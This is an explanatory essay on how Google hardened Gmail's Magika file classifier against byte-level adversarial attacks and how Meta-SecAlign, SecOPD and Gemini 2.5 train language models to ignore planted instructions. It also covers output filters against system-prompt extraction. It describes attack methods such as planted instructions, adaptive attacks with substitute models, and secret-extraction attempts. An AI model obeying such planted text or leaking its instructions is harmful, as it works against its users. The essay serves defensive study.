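Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A fast scan looks for signs of known malware. If it finds nothing, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDF or JavaScript, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. That software includes Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and assigns it to one of 113 types. According to Google, Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, which let specialised document scanners check 11% more files.

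Magika doesn't look for malware itself, so it is an easy target to overlook. But if it mislabels a malicious file, the file goes to a scanner that isn't built to recognise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel 90% of files in seven common formats, and the altered files still worked. The researchers knew the model's exact weights because Google had published Magika and Gmail used the same version. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to an account of their own, and it arrived. (They also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, so Magika's weakness alone would not have been enough.)

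Magika's developers had written that they didn't design it to withstand attacks, and had invited people to send them adversarial examples, so ignorance doesn't explain its vulnerability. Gmail used it anyway because it was more accurate than the alternatives on many important file types.

When attacks could change ten bytes, retraining the model from a different random starting point cut the success rate of attacks computed on the public version from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained several substitute models regained most of the lost success. Keeping secret which bytes the model reads also helped until the attacker trained enough substitutes.

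Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. With a perturbation budget of 10 bytes, clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, and with 15 bytes it fell below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time, and the researchers did not pursue the method further. However, they computed the training attacks on the public model, while Mądry and colleagues attack the model being trained. That stronger procedure might have given more protection, but it probably would have reduced accuracy at least as much.

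The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. In standard AES, which works on 16-byte blocks, changing one byte affects four bytes of the block after one round and all 16 after two. One round therefore leaves enough of the file's pattern for a network to learn from, but an attacker without the key can't easily work out which changes will mislead the network.

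Even an attacker who could train hundreds of substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against this defence. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers found that one round did not reduce accuracy much, but further rounds reduced it significantly. They give no exact figure for the single round in their text.

Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It counts as hardening because the network has to learn from scrambled bytes, but it is not adversarial training, and its protection depends on a secret key. Someone who obtained the key and the weights could still compute an attack, and someone who could test changes directly on the deployed model would do better than by using substitute models. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system.

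This case fits well with the explanation that teams avoid adversarial training because it reduces accuracy. The Gmail team knew about the threat and had adversarial training working, but chose a defence that reduced accuracy less. The case also suggests that a general awareness of attackers isn't enough to make a team harden its model. Criminals had long been sending malware through email, but Gmail changed the model only after researchers showed that an attack worked on the real product.

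### Training language models to ignore planted instructions

Developers of language models can see the threat more easily. Security researchers have used planted text to attack Google's Bard, Slack's AI assistant and Anthropic's Claude, among others. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection, which includes these attacks, as the top risk for applications built on language models. The methods used to harden image models don't carry over directly to planted text, but developers can still train a language model on examples of attacks.

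The most open example comes from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*. The researchers, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned (trained further) Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting weights for commercial use. They built about 19,000 training examples in the following way:

1. Take an ordinary request and the text that goes with it. For example, a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a text, and the text is "Omelette".
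2. Plant an unrelated instruction in the text, such as a question about the origins of yoga. In 45% of the examples it comes before the original text and in 45% after it. The remaining 10% imitate a finished answer followed by a new request.
3. Have the original model answer the request without the planted question. This is the preferred answer. Then have it answer only the planted question, which gives the rejected answer.
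4. Train the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one when it reads the text with the planted question.

For the last step they used a method called direct preference optimization, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the attacked input, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training makes the recipe twice as likely and the answer about yoga a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.46.

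The model's usefulness depends heavily on where the planted instruction appears in the training examples. An earlier recipe, SecAlign, always put it at the end, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In tasks that involve tools, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and similar jobs that require tools, SecAlign cut the share of completed tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%. The new recipe raised it to 84.5%, although only this Llama model showed that gain. The new recipe's largest loss across eight measures of usefulness was 2.7 points.

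The final training run took seven hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $168 at $3 per GPU-hour. The experiments used to develop the training recipe must have cost far more.

Because this method grades whole answers, it has trouble with an answer that does what the user asked and then obeys the planted instruction. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that grades each token (a word or part of a word). The model in training reads the attacked text and writes an answer. The original model reads the same text without the attack, and training compares the probabilities the two models give each token of that answer. Suppose the user asked about biodiversity, and the answer explains it but ends with a sentence about winter because of the planted instruction. If the model in training gives "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the original model gives it 0.001, training makes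 that word less likely and leaves the explanation of biodiversity mostly unchanged.

Google has used this kind of training in a product, Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to find thousands of planted instructions that worked. They then generated safe responses for the model to imitate, and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. They noticed no loss in general ability.

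The three projects tested their models with fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the defence, and with adaptive attacks. Each figure below is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 94.0% |
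| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 18% | 42% |

The tests differ, so the figures can be compared only between versions of the same model. For Llama and Qwen, the fixed attacks come from AgentDojo and the adaptive ones from tests in which the model only writes text. The adaptive attack on Llama also used the model's weights, a level of access that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. For Gemini, the fixed attacks had been optimised against Gemini 2.0, and the last column averages six combinations of attack and scenario.

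Fixed attacks make all of these defences look better than they are, except perhaps SecOPD. Peng and colleagues also tested each defence with an adaptive attack, training a separate attacking model against it and counting an attack as successful if any of ten tries worked. Meta-SecAlign stopped almost all the fixed attacks on Llama but did little to stop the adaptive attack on Qwen. Against SecOPD, the team's own defence, the adaptive attack had a much lower success rate of 9.0%. However, nobody outside the team had had much time to attack the new model, and the team expects that stronger attacks may break it.

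Shi and colleagues report that the training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini by about 47% on average, which appears to mean percentage points, since the average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. One attack's success rate fell from 98.6% to 0%, but another attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario that used a calendar tool left out of the training. The two models compared are also different generations of Gemini, so they differ in more than this training. The researchers think the newer model's greater ability may have made it easier to attack in some ways, because it follows instructions better, including planted ones.

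OpenAI and Anthropic also work on the problem, but outsiders can test only their finished products, which may combine training with filters, so it is hard to say how much the training contributes. When Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 0.2% of cases. On a benchmark of harmless instructions planted in ordinary text, at least one of six attempts worked in 52.6% of cases. The rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap, at 2.3% and 74.6%. The companies may have concentrated on planted instructions that lead to harmful actions, which would be a sensible priority.

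### What customers inherit from a provider

Most companies don't train their own language models. They pay a provider for access or download a model, and their products inherit whatever robustness the provider trained into it. So one team's work can protect thousands of products, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection.

This is hardening by default, which the developers of PyTorch and XGBoost can't offer because a classifier's perturbation budget depends on the data. In almost every product, a language model can follow the same rule of using text from outside without obeying it. Meta-SecAlign learned this rule from generic requests and also applied it to tasks with tools, which were not in its training data. The training only helps if the customer's software correctly marks which text comes from outside.

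Hardening is also easier to justify when many customers share the expense. Suppose it costs a provider $1 million a year and saves each customer $500 in damage. One customer couldn't justify the expense, but 10,000 customers together save $5 million. Any loss of quality, however, recurs with every customer. If the hardened model were worse at ordinary work and cost each customer $600 a year, that would exceed the $500 saved, and each new customer would increase the total loss. A provider therefore has a strong reason to insist on methods that leave ordinary performance almost intact.

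Customers also inherit the model's weaknesses. An attacker can get access to the same model, develop an attack in private, and then use it against many products that run on that model. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop.

A customer who discovers such a weakness often can't repair it. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reports 2026 data from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and tracks how many of the flaws it finds get fixed. Companies had resolved 38.4% of the serious flaws in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of system. The year before, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* put the figure for generative AI at 21%, compared with 69% for serious flaws overall.

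Help Net Security lists three causes of the low repair rate: too few people understand both security and AI, many AI projects are new, and repairs often depend on the model's vendor. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, told SecurityBrief that the rate is largely due to problems inside the models, which security staff "often cannot fix directly". Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* says the harder repairs involve redesign, coordination with vendors or retraining.

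Cobalt benefits from these findings because it sells continuous testing, the remedy Ollmann recommends. The figures also cover every kind of flaw in an AI application, including ordinary ones that expose its database to attack. They show that these flaws go unfixed longer, but not how many are prompt injections that only a provider could fix.

Customers who have the weights of an open model are in a better position because, with some expertise, they could harden their own copy. The smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, with 8 billion parameters, takes less than half an hour to train on eight GPUs. Customers could also adjust a single number to choose a setting between the original and the hardened model, without further training.

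Providers could let others turn a defence on or off. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider computes five special tokens that a customer can put in front of any input. In tests on four small open models, these tokens cut the average success rate of an optimised attack from 95.2% to 48.8%. Leaving them out restores the original model exactly. Customers can't compute new tokens without the model's weights, so if attackers find a way round the existing ones, customers again have to wait for the provider.

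The public Magika model lacks Gmail's protection, and a key that came with every copy would no longer be secret. Google has published the code, but anyone who wants the same defence has to choose a key, collect their own training data and train a new model.

### Filters in application code

A customer who can't change the model can still check its output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a login token, into a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker posing as a user tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

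Instructions never to reveal the secrets failed after 49 rounds. Repeating security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds. A filter outside the model, which blocked any reply that contained a piece of the instructions, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. (The researchers describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the smaller number may be for each of the two set-ups that included the filter.)

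The filter held because its task is much easier. An attacker can ask for a password in endless ways, but the filter only has to recognise the password itself. It also applies the same rule to every reply, however the request was phrased. Application code can protect actions in a similar way. If the code lets an email assistant write only to addresses its user has approved, the assistant can't forward the inbox to a stranger, even if a planted instruction has taken over the model.

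However, the filter was almost certain to get a perfect score, because it blocked replies on nearly the same basis that the researchers used to count leaks. They counted a leak when a reply contained a secret or a passage from the instructions word for word. They acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss secrets that the model rewords, encodes or spells out letter by letter.

The study also doesn't show that training fails, because the defences inside the model were mostly written instructions and none involved training like that of Meta-SecAlign or Gemini 2.5. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored too low to have contained even one secret. Six of the seven researchers work at Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such systems, and the paper recommends those tools.

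Training can work together with defences outside the model. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues cut an attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2% by adding a warning not to reveal private information. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.0, which lacked the training, was 10.8%. The warning therefore accounted for most of the reduction here, though it would also interfere when a user wants to share private information.

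### What the adopters have in common

Google hardened both Gmail's classifier and Gemini under similar conditions. Both systems take input from strangers, researchers had shown that attacks on them worked, and the company had specialists who could develop a defence. Those specialists, or close colleagues, also controlled the training. The Gmail study's co-authors include Magika's developers and researchers from Google DeepMind, so the project bridged the gap between modellers and security specialists that many practitioners describe.

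Magika's developers understood its weakness and still released it without protection, so knowledge was not enough. Ready-made tools seem to matter less for teams like these, because they built what they needed, but a company without such specialists would have a much harder time. Meta-SecAlign is a fairer test of whether tools are enough, because a company that already uses Llama 3.3 can switch to a hardened version that is free and no slower. Its release alone doesn't show how many companies have switched. If few do, even though their assistants read untrusted text, a lack of tools can't be the main obstacle.

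Neither field had a serious shortage of data. Google could collect millions of files, and developers of language models can generate their own attacks and correct answers. A clinic with 2,000 scans can do neither, so these cases are little evidence of whether a lack of data would keep it from using hardened models.

The strongest pattern is that adopters chose defences with little effect on ordinary performance. Gmail's team gave up adversarial training because it lowered accuracy by a few points, and Meta-SecAlign abandoned a recipe that made the model perform worse on ordinary tasks. This fits the break-even calculation for rare attacks. It also suggests that teams with a visible attacker and a large budget may still not adopt a defence if the only available method makes the product noticeably worse.

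But these cases are few, and they are not a random sample. Companies have more reason to publish a defence that worked than one they abandoned, and Gmail's researchers published theirs once it was in place. A bank that hardened its fraud model, or a manufacturer of face recognition locks, might well keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. Published cases therefore can't show how common hardening is in fraud detection, biometrics, driving or defence. The defence contractor's team that imposed its own security requirements, for instance, is known only because one of its members gave an anonymous interview.
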